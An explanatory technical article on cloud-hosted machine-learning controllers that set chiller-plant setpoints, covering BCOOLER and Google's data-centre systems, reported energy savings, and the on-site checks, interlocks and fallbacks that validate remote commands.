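# Cloud-hosted control of facilities and local fallback: how remote setpoints are checked, lost and overridden

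## What the remote service decides and what stays on site

Large buildings, data centres and industrial sites use automatic controllers to hold temperatures, pressures and flows at target values called setpoints. At most sites, rules stored on the premises determine the setpoints. Some owners and vendors now use a machine-learning system in the cloud instead. This remote service reads the site's sensors over a network, computes new setpoints every few minutes and sends them back. Controllers on site check the values and drive the equipment (the plant) towards them. The older rules stay on site as a fallback for when the site loses the service, rejects its output or switches it off. Cooling plants are the best documented example of this arrangement.

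### The chiller plant

A water-cooled chiller plant moves heat out of a building through two loops of water. In the chilled-water loop, pumps send cold water to coils inside the building, fans blow warm air across the coils, and the water returns warmer. A chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, moves heat from the returning water to the condenser-water loop. Pumps carry the condenser water to outdoor cooling towers, where part of it evaporates and the heat leaves with the air. In cold weather, some plants can stop the chillers' compressors and use outside air for cooling, which engineers call free cooling. Plants for larger buildings often have several chillers, towers and pumps, for capacity and as spares, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). The paper reports tests of a learned controller on two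 such plants, conducted with the building-controls supplier Trane.

ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes how demand for cooling passes through this chain one machine at a time. When a room warms up, its controller opens a damper to admit more cool air. The pressure in the duct drops, so the fan speeds up. The coil has more air to cool, so its valve opens and more water, or warmer water, returns to the chiller. The chiller works harder, the condenser water heats up, and the tower fans speed up. When the running chillers can no longer meet the load, another one has to start.

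Many combinations of setpoints will meet the same load, and some use much less electricity than others. Finding an efficient combination is difficult because the machines do best under different conditions. *Baseline Control Systems in the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory* (Pertzborn and Veronica, 2021), a guide to a test facility at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an air-handling unit that may perform best with water at 1.7 °C, while the chiller that supplies it may do better producing water at 12.8 °C. The water temperature therefore has to be chosen for the plant as a whole.

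### The layers of control

At the bottom are sensors and actuators, i.e. the valves, dampers and motors that physically change something. A local controller joins them into a loop. In the coil example, a sensor measures the air leaving the coil, the controller compares the reading with the setpoint, and the valve opens or closes to reduce the difference. Most such loops in buildings use proportional-integral control. In simplified form, the command to the valve is

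$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_I \int e(t)\, dt$$

where $e$ is the difference between the measurement and the setpoint, and $K_p$ and $K_I$ are constants that a technician tunes for each loop. The first term responds to the present error. The second grows for as long as an error persists, and so removes the constant offset that the first can leave behind. The setpoint enters the formula in one place only, inside $e$. A remote service that changes it leaves the tuning, the sensor and the valve as they were.

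The building management system (BMS) sits above the local loops and links sensors, controllers and operators' screens. It also holds the sequence of operations, the fixed rules that determine which machines run and at what setpoints. Engineers write these rules from experience and basic physics, and some are published. ASHRAE's *Addendum x to Guideline 36-2018* (2021), for example, added sequences for chilled-water plants. But there are many possible combinations of setpoints, and the best one changes with the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment. Luo and colleagues found that the rules at their sites handled the trade-off between tower power and chiller power only coarsely.

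The remote service takes over supervisory control, which means choosing setpoints and operating modes. At one of the Trane sites, this covered twelve values. ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls* defines a local loop as the sensors, controllers and controlled devices of a single system, excluding remote functions such as resetting a setpoint or starting and stopping equipment.

| What the service set | Permitted range |
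|---|---|
| Chilled-water temperature, separately for each of three chillers | 40–52 °F (4–11 °C) |
| Number of chillers running their compressors | 0–3 |
| Number of cooling towers running | 1–3 |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40–100 °F (4–38 °C) |
| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
| Number of condenser-water pumps | 1–3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water loop | 12.5–20 psi |
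| Number of chilled-water pumps | 1–3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0–3 |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42–52 °F (6–11 °C) |

All control below the level of these values stayed on site. For example, a packaged controller from the manufacturer normally runs a chiller's refrigeration process, and Pertzborn and Veronica note that a building's own control system can typically only switch the machine on and off. The BMS in the trials ran safety checks on each incoming value and could alter it before passing it on. By default the plant ran on the sequence of operations, and the service had no effect until a BMS operator flipped a switch to enable it.

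Industrial engineers usually map such layers with the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, calls the model "still a widely accepted framework". Level 0 contains the sensors and actuators, and Level 1 contains the local controllers. Level 2 supervises a single process and includes the operators' screens. Level 3 supervises the whole site and stores its historical data. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. In a chiller plant, the BMS covers roughly Levels 2 and 3.

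A cloud service fits the Purdue levels awkwardly because it does the work of Level 2 or 3 from beyond Level 5. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between adjacent levels, so that a Level 4 device cannot communicate directly with Levels 2, 1 or 0. Under that rule, a setpoint from the cloud should reach the chiller through an intermediary on site. The guide also describes a newer three-tier scheme for internet-connected industrial equipment, in which commands pass from an enterprise tier through a platform tier, possibly in the cloud, to an edge tier near the machines. This scheme is closer to how a remote service is built, but the Purdue levels show more clearly which functions can continue when the upper levels are cut off.

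Interlocks are wired or programmed rules that block or stop equipment in an unsafe condition, whatever the setpoint. The most elaborate are the safety instrumented systems used in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants. NIST notes that these systems are often independent of all other control systems, so that a fault in ordinary control does not disable them.

### Why minutes are enough

The layers run at very different speeds. In NIST's laboratory the local loops recalculate every 10 seconds, and in industry some loops cycle in milliseconds. The service in the Trane trials worked in steps of five minutes and had one minute of each step in which to produce its decision. A plant that combined that service with loops like the laboratory's would see each loop act 30 times for every new setpoint. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning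 in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) control, write the relation as

$$\Delta t_a = N\,\Delta t_s, \qquad N \gg 1$$

where $\Delta t_a$ is the time between new setpoints and $\Delta t_s$ the time between actions of the local loop.

Setpoints would have to change slowly even without a network, because the plant's control loops need time to settle after each change. If the next change comes too early, the controlled temperature or pressure can start to oscillate. ASHRAE therefore advises making the interval between changes longer than the loop's settling time. Where one loop supplies the setpoint of another, the interval should exceed the settling time of the faster, inner loop.

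This gap makes remote control possible. A two-second network delay could upset a fast pressure loop, but it hardly matters to a value that is due every five minutes. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that room temperature and carbon dioxide levels change slowly enough to leave several minutes between actions. That is enough time for a computationally heavy search over many options, which would be far too slow inside a local loop. A loop holding water at 7 °C also needs no outside message to keep it there, although the 7 °C setpoint becomes outdated over minutes or hours as the weather and the load change.

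However, the margin varies between decisions. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes. In the Trane trials, a constraint kept chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours, so a decision to stop one can remain in effect after the connection that delivered it is lost. Luo and colleagues left the order in which chillers start and stop out of the service's control because it could change only every few weeks.

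### Advice, setpoints and direct drive

A remote service can be connected to a plant in three ways. It can make recommendations that a person carries out or ignores. It can write setpoints that the local loops follow. Or it can drive the equipment directly, computing valve positions and motor speeds.

Advice is the easiest option to introduce but the slowest to act on. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe it as suitable for owners whose policies restrict automation, and as a middle stage between passive monitoring and autonomous control. It is also the closest to official guidance for critical infrastructure. CISA and its partners tell operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency, and to keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

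Direct drive requires much more of the site. The learned policy replaces the local loop, so it needs authority over each actuator, and its designers have to write the comfort requirements into its training objective. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues find that a low-level controller usually remains in place to correct actions that would break equipment limits. Running such a policy from the cloud would also remove most of the time margin, since commands would have to arrive at the loop's rate. A broken link would leave the actuators without a controller unless the site kept one ready.

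Setpoint writing lies between these two and is the main subject from here on. It requires little more than a setpoint that an outside system can overwrite, for instance through BACnet, a common protocol for building equipment. The Trane service belongs in this class even though it also switched machines on and off, because ASHRAE counts the sequencing of chillers, pumps and fans as supervisory control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes the trials this way, with a learner tuning the targets of a trusted controller.

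Google's data centres moved from advice to automatic control between 2016 and 2018. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described neural networks that predicted a facility's future energy efficiency, and others that predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation stayed within operating limits. In tests on a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 percent. Staff had to vet and carry out the recommendations, however, and *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that operators found this took too much effort and supervision. DataCentreNews UK quoted one operator, Dan Fuenffinger, as saying that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes. In August 2018, Google announced a system that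 had been running for about nine months, in which the cloud service sent instructions straight to the site every five minutes, under eight safety mechanisms. Google called this direct control. No person carried out the instructions, but the local control system still verified each one before implementing it.

Gamble and Gao report average savings of around 30 percent from the automatic system. That figure is not comparable with the earlier 40 percent, because the earlier figure came from tests at a single live data centre and Google limited the newer system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability.

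Large data-centre operators later used comparable methods to tune cooling setpoints, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026). Adoption has been slower in ordinary buildings. *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (2026) reports that industry adoption of advanced control is still limited, partly because setting it up at each site is costly and complex.

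A site that carries out the service's recommendations automatically has to be ready for three kinds of failure. The connection can fail, so that measurements stop reaching the service or setpoints stop reaching the plant. The model can fail, so that setpoints arrive on time but are wrong, for example because a sensor has drifted since the model was trained. The vendor can also close, drop the product or revoke access, after which setpoints stop permanently.

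## How the remote service chooses setpoints

What a plant loses in any of these failures depends on how the service chooses its setpoints. The best documented example is BCOOLER, the learned controller that DeepMind, Google and Trane ran at the two Trane sites. Every five minutes it generates many setpoint combinations, predicts how the plant would respond to each, discards the risky ones and normally sends the one with the best predicted energy use.

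### One five-minute cycle

A cycle begins with measurements such as temperatures, water flows and the on/off status of machines. Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 176 available. The output is an action made up of the twelve setpoints and switching decisions in the table above.

Even while BCOOLER was in control, hand-written rules chose one of the twelve setpoints, the number of chillers to run, before the learned part started. This is one of the most consequential decisions in the plant. Because of the two-hour limit on switching, before stopping a chiller the controller must predict whether the others can carry the load for the next two hours, and the neural networks predict only 15 minutes ahead.

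The program then builds candidates for the remaining values. Trying just four levels of each continuous setpoint would give about 10 million combinations, too many to score in time. The program works through the setpoints one at a time and drops a combination as soon as it breaks one of the 59 limits on actions. It also places most of its trial values close to the current setpoint and a few further away, so that it can make fine adjustments and occasional large steps. This leaves about 100,000 candidates.

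BCOOLER feeds each candidate and the 50 measurements into ten neural networks. Each network predicts the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements will reach in that time. The networks have the same structure, but they start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order. Their predictions tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and to differ for rare ones, so BCOOLER uses the standard deviation of the predictions (the spread) as a measure of uncertainty.

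A candidate survives only if, for every constrained measurement with an upper limit,

$$\mu + \alpha\,\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their spread, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the degree of caution. For a lower limit, the margin applies in the opposite direction. The trials used $\alpha = 1$.

Suppose the water supplied to the building must stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C). One candidate has a predicted maximum of 44.2°F and a spread of 0.5, which add up to 44.7, so it passes. Another has a predicted maximum of 44.6°F and a spread of 0.6, which add up to 45.2, so the program drops it even though the prediction is within the limit. With $\alpha = 0$ both would pass, and with $\alpha = 2$ both would fail.

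The filter makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out. If the spread were the true standard error of a normally distributed prediction, a candidate that only just passed would still exceed the limit about one time in six. The spread also misses any error that all ten networks share, for instance because they learned from the same faulty sensor. Luo and colleagues treated the limits on actions as absolute, since the program can check each action before sending it, but tolerated a small amount of violation of the limits on measured values. In the live test for which they report this comparison, BCOOLER stayed within the limits on measured values about as often as Trane's rules did.

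BCOOLER then picks one of the surviving candidates. In 95 percent of cycles, it adds the spread to each candidate's predicted energy use as a penalty and takes the lowest score. In the other 5 percent it explores, subtracting the spread instead and drawing at random, with better scores more likely to be drawn. For example, if one candidate has a predicted average power of 300 kW and a spread of 5, and another has 295 kW and a spread of 15, BCOOLER normally picks the first, which has the lower score (305 against 310). In an exploratory cycle, the second has the lower score (280 against 295) and is more likely to be drawn. A full day has 288 cycles, so about 14 would be exploratory. Exploratory actions have passed the same safety filter as the rest.

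All of this must finish within the one minute allowed for a decision. If no candidate remains, BCOOLER sends nothing and the plant returns to its sequence of operations.

### Learning from one plant

The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so BCOOLER could learn only from operating records. One example every five minutes gives roughly 10,000 a month, which is very little for a neural network. The team also had less than a year of records from the rule-based controller, but these were poor training data because that controller seldom varied its setpoints. A network could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the load alone, and early versions did so, ignoring the setpoints altogether. Such a model may score well on ordinary accuracy tests, but it is useless for control because it predicts nearly the same energy use for every candidate setpoint.

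Luo and colleagues dealt with this by testing whether the model had learned some known facts about chiller plants. They changed one setpoint in a recorded situation, kept everything else the same, and compared the change in the forecast with what engineers and past data led them to expect. For example, at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling), running two chillers takes more power than running one, but at 800 tons it takes less. The team collected a few dozen such relationships, and the average score across them became the main criterion for deploying a new model. Reducing the inputs to 50 improved that score but sometimes reduced raw accuracy. The team also stopped training on the rule-based records, although there were about ten times as many of them. It used only data from BCOOLER's own time in control, which made the exploratory cycles valuable.

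### The trials and their savings

The first site was a university, where the chiller plant served several campus buildings. The second was a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so that both would run under similar weather and weekly patterns of demand. The team excluded the two hours after each change of control, when the previous controller might still be affecting the plant. It then grouped the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers only within the same band, and weighted each band by the time spent in it.

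BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy than rule-based control at the university and 13 percent less at the commercial complex. Part of the savings came from colder condenser water. Rule-based control held the condenser water temperature setpoint constant, while BCOOLER usually set it lower. This made the cooling towers use more power, but the chillers saved more than the towers added.

Trane had tuned its rules while preparing the sites, which made them harder to beat, so Luo and colleagues expect BCOOLER to save more at an average plant. But the season may have helped BCOOLER, because the tests took place between the hottest and coolest parts of the year, and it saved most in cool weather and at low load. On hot days the machines run close to full capacity, which leaves less to optimise, so a plant in a hot climate might save less than 9 percent.

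The savings also grew during the trial, but the team could not tell how much of this was due to learning, because software fixes and cooler autumn weather could also have contributed. The team also had no time to test the parts of the system separately, so the percentages apply to the whole system, including the hand-written rules for the chillers.

Google's 2018 figure of around 30 percent has a different baseline, the historical performance of its data centres before AI control. Gamble and Gao measured the energy used per ton of cooling. The improvement was 12 percent at launch and about 30 percent nine months later, as the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. Dividing by the cooling delivered corrects for changes in load, but not for new equipment or better operating practice over the same period. Alternating days with and without AI control would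 have corrected for those as well.

According to Luo and colleagues, the core algorithm used in Google's data centres was similar to BCOOLER's, but the task was easier in some ways. Cooling demand there was relatively stable, and the service did not decide how many chillers and pumps to run. The gap between Google's 30 percent energy savings and BCOOLER's 9 or 13 percent is therefore weak evidence of which controller was better.

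### What the remote host adds

The cloud offers computing power, frequent retraining and access to data from many sites, but the live control loop needs less of this than one might expect.

A good desktop computer can do the computation for a BCOOLER cycle in seconds. With 100,000 candidates and ten networks, each cycle requires a million network evaluations. The published layer sizes imply roughly a million multiplications per evaluation, or about a trillion in total. Other methods need much less computation because they train a network to output the action directly, without a search. *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) tests a controller of this kind on a simulated plant with three chillers. The controller ran on a single thread of a desktop processor and used up to 11.17 percent less energy than rule-based control,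 although it matched the cooling load less closely.

The cooling optimiser etaONE, from the German company etalytics, runs on a server inside a data centre in Bonn. NTT DATA's *AI in action* reports that the chillers used 19.1 percent less energy in the first few months. This is the operator's own figure, and it covers only the outdoor temperatures that occurred in that period.

Retraining takes more computation, but it can happen outside the live loop. BCOOLER retrained its networks on the latest data once a day and used them for every decision until the next update. If an update failed to arrive, the previous day's model could still compute setpoints, provided the site had a copy and a machine to run it on. How long that model would stay useful depends on how quickly the plant changes. Dirt and scale reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, but cleaning restores it at once, and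 recalibrating a sensor abruptly shifts its readings.

Luo and colleagues used the same algorithm at both facilities, and a checklist of data problems from the first made the second much quicker to prepare. They left transferring learned knowledge between facilities to future work.

*Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale*, a 2023 workshop paper from Amazon by Cui, Yap and colleagues, describes a much larger system, a cloud service for more than 10,000 rooftop cooling units at over 200 sites. The service sets the temperature and heat content above which a unit stops using outside air for cooling. Here too, the models are separate, with one for each site, and Amazon retrains them every quarter.

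Amazon seems to have hosted its control service in the cloud mainly for administrative reasons, rather than out of technical need. Every hour the service retrieved 157 million data points and computed setpoints for all the units, in about five minutes on average and without specialised processors. It cost $50,000 a year, or about $250 per site, against estimated savings of more than $250,000. Installing and maintaining a computer at each of the 200 sites could easily cost more than the cloud service.

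However, staff read the setpoints from Amazon's service on a web page and typed them in by hand. Cui and colleagues give two reasons for not giving the service write access: it would also have exposed more critical setpoints that could disable a unit, and operators did not yet trust the algorithm. The published evidence of savings is limited. In a test on historical data from one unit, average power was 266.5 BTU per hour, compared with 270.4 under the ASHRAE standard. This is a 1.4 percent reduction, although the paper's text gives 5 percent. Amazon withheld the results of live operation.

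### Cloud services in use by 2026

Several companies now sell services that write setpoints. One of them, Phaidra, is linked to Google's system through its chief executive, who previously led DeepMind's energy team, according to Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management*. Phaidra's cloud service uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from the results of its actions, and writes setpoints into the site's BMS.

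Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) describes the company's control service at a vaccine and medicine factory in West Point, Pennsylvania, with four connected chiller plants. The headline saving of 16.2 percent comes from a one-month demonstration at one plant in 2021, when staff reviewed each recommendation and carried it out by hand. By the end of 2022 the service was controlling all four plants automatically for an average of 84 percent of the time. Phaidra acknowledges that the results were less significant under automatic control, but gives no percentage. It attributes this to each of the four controllers optimising its own plant, although all four plants feed the same loop. In early 2023 it added a fifth controller to divide the load between the plants. Live control here does need data from several plants, but they are all on one campus.

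Trane's current product comes from BrainBox AI, which it has since acquired. Trane (2023) describes a cloud-hosted service that adjusts heating and cooling without human intervention, and advertises energy cost reductions of up to 25 percent. Trane Technologies' *How Dewakar Combines AI and Energy Innovation to Drive Sustainability* describes a project to control equipment remotely in thousands of Dollar Tree shops in North America. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports that energy use fell by nearly 15 percent at three Amazon grocery warehouses, and announces plans to extend the service to more than 30 sites.

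A possible successor forecasts a building's temperature and plans ahead, for example by cooling the building before electricity prices peak. In August 2026, Trane Technologies reported savings of up to 19 percent in early testing, over 3 percent better than BrainBox AI's existing algorithms. Field trials are still to come.

The etaONE optimiser is also available as a subscription service that writes setpoints through the BMS, according to a sales presentation (etalytics, 2024). It relies on a digital twin, a simulation of the plant that combines physical equations with operating data. A controller can try unusual actions in the simulation before it controls any real equipment, an option BCOOLER lacked.

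The publicly funded German project EISKIG used etaONE at two companies. *AI control improves energy efficiency in industrial cooling* (2026) reports that the pharmaceutical company Merck KGaA (not the American Merck) used 21 percent less electricity for cooling in the first three months. The data-centre operator Equinix saved at least 20 percent over about four months, with the AI active 76 percent of the time. *Analyse und Erweiterung industrieller Kälteversorgungssysteme zur Anwendung KI-gestützter Betriebsoptimierung* (Lademann, Weigold and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of up to 31 percent for Merck KGaA. This may be the saving under the best conditions, so the two figures need not conflict.

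| System and site | Reported saving | Conditions | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER, two sites | 9% and 13% | Three months each, against tuned rules, matched by weather and load | Developers: Luo and colleagues |
| Google data centres | About 30% | After nine months, against historical performance | Developer and operator: Gamble and Gao |
| Phaidra, Merck in West Point | 16.2% | One month at one plant, with staff carrying out the advice | Vendor: Phaidra |
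| BrainBox AI, Amazon warehouses | Nearly 15% | Three pilot sites | Customer and vendor: Amazon |
| etaONE, Merck KGaA | 21% | First three months, against conventional control | Project partners: *AI control improves energy efficiency in industrial cooling* |
| etaONE, Equinix | At least 20% | About four months, active 76% of the time | Project partners: *AI control improves energy efficiency in industrial cooling* |
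| etaONE, Bonn (server on site) | 19.1% | Chillers only, first few months | Operator: NTT DATA |

Every figure in the table comes from an organisation that built, sold or used the system. The BCOOLER trials deserve the most weight because the team published its matching procedure, whereas the company announcements contain little more than a percentage.

The reported saving can also vary considerably depending on which equipment is counted. MSP Channel's *Equinix uses AI to increase energy efficiency by up to 9%* gives the gain at a Frankfurt data centre as a share of the building's infrastructure, whereas etalytics advertises a 49.3 percent saving at Equinix for the equipment "in scope". Both figures could be accurate, because halving the consumption of equipment that uses a fifth of the energy saves only 10 percent of the total. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that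 published savings are not always comparable and may be of little use in predicting what operators would achieve at their own facilities.

The newest applications respond to the thermal state of the servers as well as to the weather. NTT Data and Daikin planned to start a trial in July 2026 of a system that predicts this state and adjusts the cooling to match, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. Phaidra sells a controller for liquid-cooled AI servers, whose heat output can jump when a computing job starts. Phaidra claims in *Liquid Cooling Agent* that the controller cut temperature spikes from 5–6°C to about 1°C in production testing. Such spikes leave much less time than weather changes do for a round trip to a distant server.

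## How local controllers check incoming setpoints

A setpoint has normally passed the remote service's own safety filter before it reaches the site. The site checks it again because the filter may have used bad data, the message may have been changed or delayed on the way, or someone else may have sent it. Developers have published little about these local checks. Luo and colleagues mention only that the BMS checked each action and could modify it. The list below combines checks from several systems and standards, in the order they would be applied to a message.

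| Check | Example of a command that fails | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and integrity | A write from an unknown device, or a message altered in transit | Reject |
| Age and sequence number | A setpoint that arrives after a newer one | Reject |
| Allowed range | Chilled water at 38°F where the range is 40–52°F | Reject or trim |
| Size of change | A valve moving from 30% to 90% in one step | Trim |
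| Minimum run and rest times | Stopping a chiller 20 minutes after it started | Delay |
| Present plant state | A free-cooling setpoint while the compressors are running | Reject or ignore |
| Interlocks | Running a chiller without water flow | Block or stop the equipment |

### Sender, age and range

BACnet dates from a time when few people worried about attacks on building controls, according to ASHRAE's *Managed BACnet Guidance* (2025). On an ordinary BACnet network, any device can write to any writable value on any other device, according to *Changing the BACnet Present Value*, a support page from the protocol-software vendor Chipkin. A newer version, BACnet Secure Connect, encrypts the traffic and requires each device to hold a certificate, so the receiver can detect unrecognised devices and altered messages. ASHRAE treats deciding what a recognised device may do (authorisation) as a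 separate task. A site that gives a cloud service a certificate must still restrict the service to the dozen or so values it is supposed to set.

A valid certificate shows only that the sender holds the right key. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues), a review of research on cloud-based control up to 2026, lists stolen credentials and unsafe model updates among the failures that can affect a physical plant. In either case, a bad command would come with a valid certificate, so only the later checks could catch it.

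A BACnet write contains a value and a priority, but not the time the service calculated the value. If the service adds a timestamp and a number that rises with each message, a gateway on site can drop messages that are too old or out of order. This also stops an attacker from recording a valid command and resending it later. With a five-minute cycle, a maximum age of one or two cycles seems reasonable. If messages stop altogether, the site needs a timeout instead. A setpoint with a recent timestamp could still depend on old measurements. BCOOLER, for example, filled short gaps in sensor data with earlier readings.

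The range check is the simplest, but the site has to choose between rejecting an out-of-range value and trimming it to the nearest limit. Suppose a software update makes the service send chilled-water setpoints in Celsius to a controller that reads them as Fahrenheit. A setpoint of 7°C is then read as 7°F, far below the minimum of 40°F. Trimming it to 40°F makes the plant produce the coldest water allowed, and the error may go unnoticed for days. Rejecting it keeps the last good setpoint and can raise an alarm. Trimming makes more sense for a value just outside the range, where the intended setpoint was probably close to the limit. Luo and colleagues found unit errors of this kind, with sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in their constraints.

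Some limits also move. One constraint in the Trane trials amounts to

$$t_1 \le \min(h_3,\; T + 3), \qquad T = \max\big(h_1,\; \min(l_1,\; l_1 - s\,(o_1 - l_2))\big)$$

where $t_1$ is a measured temperature, $T$ is a target, $s = (l_1 - h_1)/(h_2 - l_2)$ is the rate at which the target falls, and the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values that the facility manager chose. The target appears to slide with some other measurement $o_1$, such as the outdoor temperature. As $o_1$ rises from $l_2$ to $h_2$, the target falls in a straight line from $l_1$ to $h_1$. The measured temperature may be up to 3 degrees above the target, but never above $h_3$.

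For example, suppose the target falls from 50°F to 42°F as the outdoor temperature rises from 60°F to 80°F, with $h_3$ at 52°F. The limit is then 49°F at 70°F outside and 45°F at 80°F outside. A local controller that stored only the fixed range of 40–52°F would accept a setpoint of 48°F in both cases, although at 80°F outside the water would be 3 degrees above the limit.

### Size of change

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, give an exact rule for limiting the size of a change. Their learned controller runs on a small computer inside a hotel and computes valve positions every five minutes. Each one passes through

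$$\bar a_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(\bar a_{t-1} + \mathrm{clip}(a_t - \bar a_{t-1},\, \pm 10),\; 0,\; 100\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the requested position in percent, $\bar a_{t-1}$ is the last command that the equipment carried out, and "clip" cuts a number off at the stated limits. The inner clip limits the change to 10 percentage points per cycle, and the outer one keeps the position between 0 and 100 percent.

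Suppose the valve is at 30 percent and a faulty model outputs 90 percent in every cycle. Under the rule, the successive commands are 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, so the valve still reaches the bad setting, but more slowly. The sixth command goes out 25 minutes after the first, which gives an operator or another check some time to detect the fault. A second rule ignores changes below 2 points and holds the valve still for three cycles, so reaching 90 percent could take more than six cycles. If the hold applied after every step, the last command would come 75 minutes after the first.

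A rate limit delays good commands as much as bad ones. If a hotel ballroom fills with people and needs the valve at 90 percent, the room still has to wait at least 25 minutes. A site therefore has to set the limit according to how fast the load can change as well as how much damage a bad command could do.

The rule measures each change from the last executed command, whoever issued it. This matters when control returns from the BMS to the learned controller. For example, the BMS may have been in charge for an hour and have the valve at 70 percent, while the learned controller's own last command was 20 percent. If the learned controller then requests 30 percent, the published rule moves the valve to 60 percent. If the rule measured from the learned controller's own last command instead, the request would count as a 10-point change and the valve would drop 40 points.

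The system has so far run only in shadow mode, where the clamp was rarely needed, so there is no record yet of how the clamp performs against a real fault.

### Timers, plant state and interlocks

Minimum run and rest times protect equipment that wears out when it starts and stops too often. BACnet has a standard property for minimum run time, which OPC Foundation's *Variable Minimum_On_Time* defines as the number of seconds a machine has to stay on after a command switches it on. If a stop command arrives too early, the controller normally delays it until that time has passed.

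Delaying a command can make it out of date. Suppose a service sends a stop command half an hour after a chiller starts, and the two-hour rule from the Trane trials applies. If the site stores the command and runs it when the timer expires, the chiller stops 90 minutes later, when the load may have doubled. It is safer to discard the command and let the service send a new one, or to store it and repeat the other checks when the timer expires.

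The check against the present plant state tests whether a command makes sense for what the plant is doing now. BCOOLER always sent setpoints for both mechanical and free cooling, and the plant ignored those that did not apply to the current mode. Combinations of setpoints are harder to check. A water temperature of 52°F and the lowest pressure setting for the chilled-water loop are each within the permitted range, but together they give the building warm water at a low flow. The heat that chilled water can carry away is proportional to its flow multiplied by its temperature rise, so the combination reduces cooling in two ways.

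Checking values one by one can create a bad combination. Suppose the service sends commands to stop one of two chillers and lower the other's setpoint to compensate. If the site accepts the stop but rejects the new setpoint, the plant is left in a state that the service never evaluated. A site can avoid this by accepting or rejecting all the changes together. According to a public summary by Mortier, BOSS, a 2013 research system for large buildings, handled updates to several devices as a single transaction and took failure cases into account.

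The site should also report what it actually did. If the BMS changes 44°F to 46°F and the service records 44°F, the model will learn from a setpoint the plant never used. Ali, Rehman and colleagues train their controller on the executed command for this reason.

Interlocks are the last safeguard. A flow switch stops a chiller when water stops moving through it, and a low-temperature cutout stops it before the water freezes. Interlocks respond to the physical condition, so they work equally well whether the cause is a bad setpoint, a broken pump or an operator's mistake. They protect the equipment but can interrupt the service it provides, because a chiller that has tripped no longer cools anything.

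### Google's eight mechanisms

The most complete public list of safeguards for a cloud-controlled plant is still the one that Gamble and Gao published for Google's data centres in 2018:

1. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence.
2. Two layers of verification check each action before the plant carries it out.
3. The cloud service and the physical infrastructure communicate constantly.
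4. Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety constraints.
5. If the AI violates a constraint, the system automatically fails over to a neutral state.
6. The transfer is smooth, to prevent sudden changes.
7. Rules and heuristics on site serve as a backup.
8. A human override is always available and takes precedence over the AI.

Only the first two examine a command before it takes effect. The other six detect trouble or limit its consequences, and several concern the handover to the fallback. This division seems sensible because nobody can list every bad command in advance.

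In the two-layer verification, the cloud service first checks the chosen action against safety constraints that the data-centre operators defined. The local control system then checks the instruction against its own constraints. Gamble and Gao write that this keeps the plant within local limits and leaves operators in control of the boundaries. They do not give the limits or say whether the local system rejects an instruction that fails or adjusts it to fit.

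### How independent two checks are

A second check is most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose each check misses 1 bad command in 100. If the misses are independent, both checks miss only 1 in 10,000. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with a simple model:

$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

where $p$ is the chance that one check misses and $\beta$ is the share of misses with a common cause. If $\beta$ is only one tenth, both checks miss roughly 1 bad command in 900, so the pair is about ten times worse than the independent calculation suggests. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for cooling plants.

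Checking setpoints against the same list of limits in the cloud and on site still protects against some failures. If a bug in the cloud software skips the first check, or an intruder takes over the cloud account, the on-site check will catch a value outside the limits. However, neither check can catch an error in the list.

Such errors are likely. Before the Trane trials, the facility managers had never had to write down their constraints in this form, and the list the team made for BCOOLER turned out to be too strict in places. Sometimes the limits contradicted one another and left no permitted action. In other cases Trane's own rules led to actions that BCOOLER was forbidden to take, and the team relaxed the limits. People can notice an over-strict limit because the controller gets stuck or does worse than expected, but there is no such sign of a loose limit until something goes wrong.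 The errors that Luo and colleagues found therefore probably underrepresent loose limits, which are the dangerous kind.

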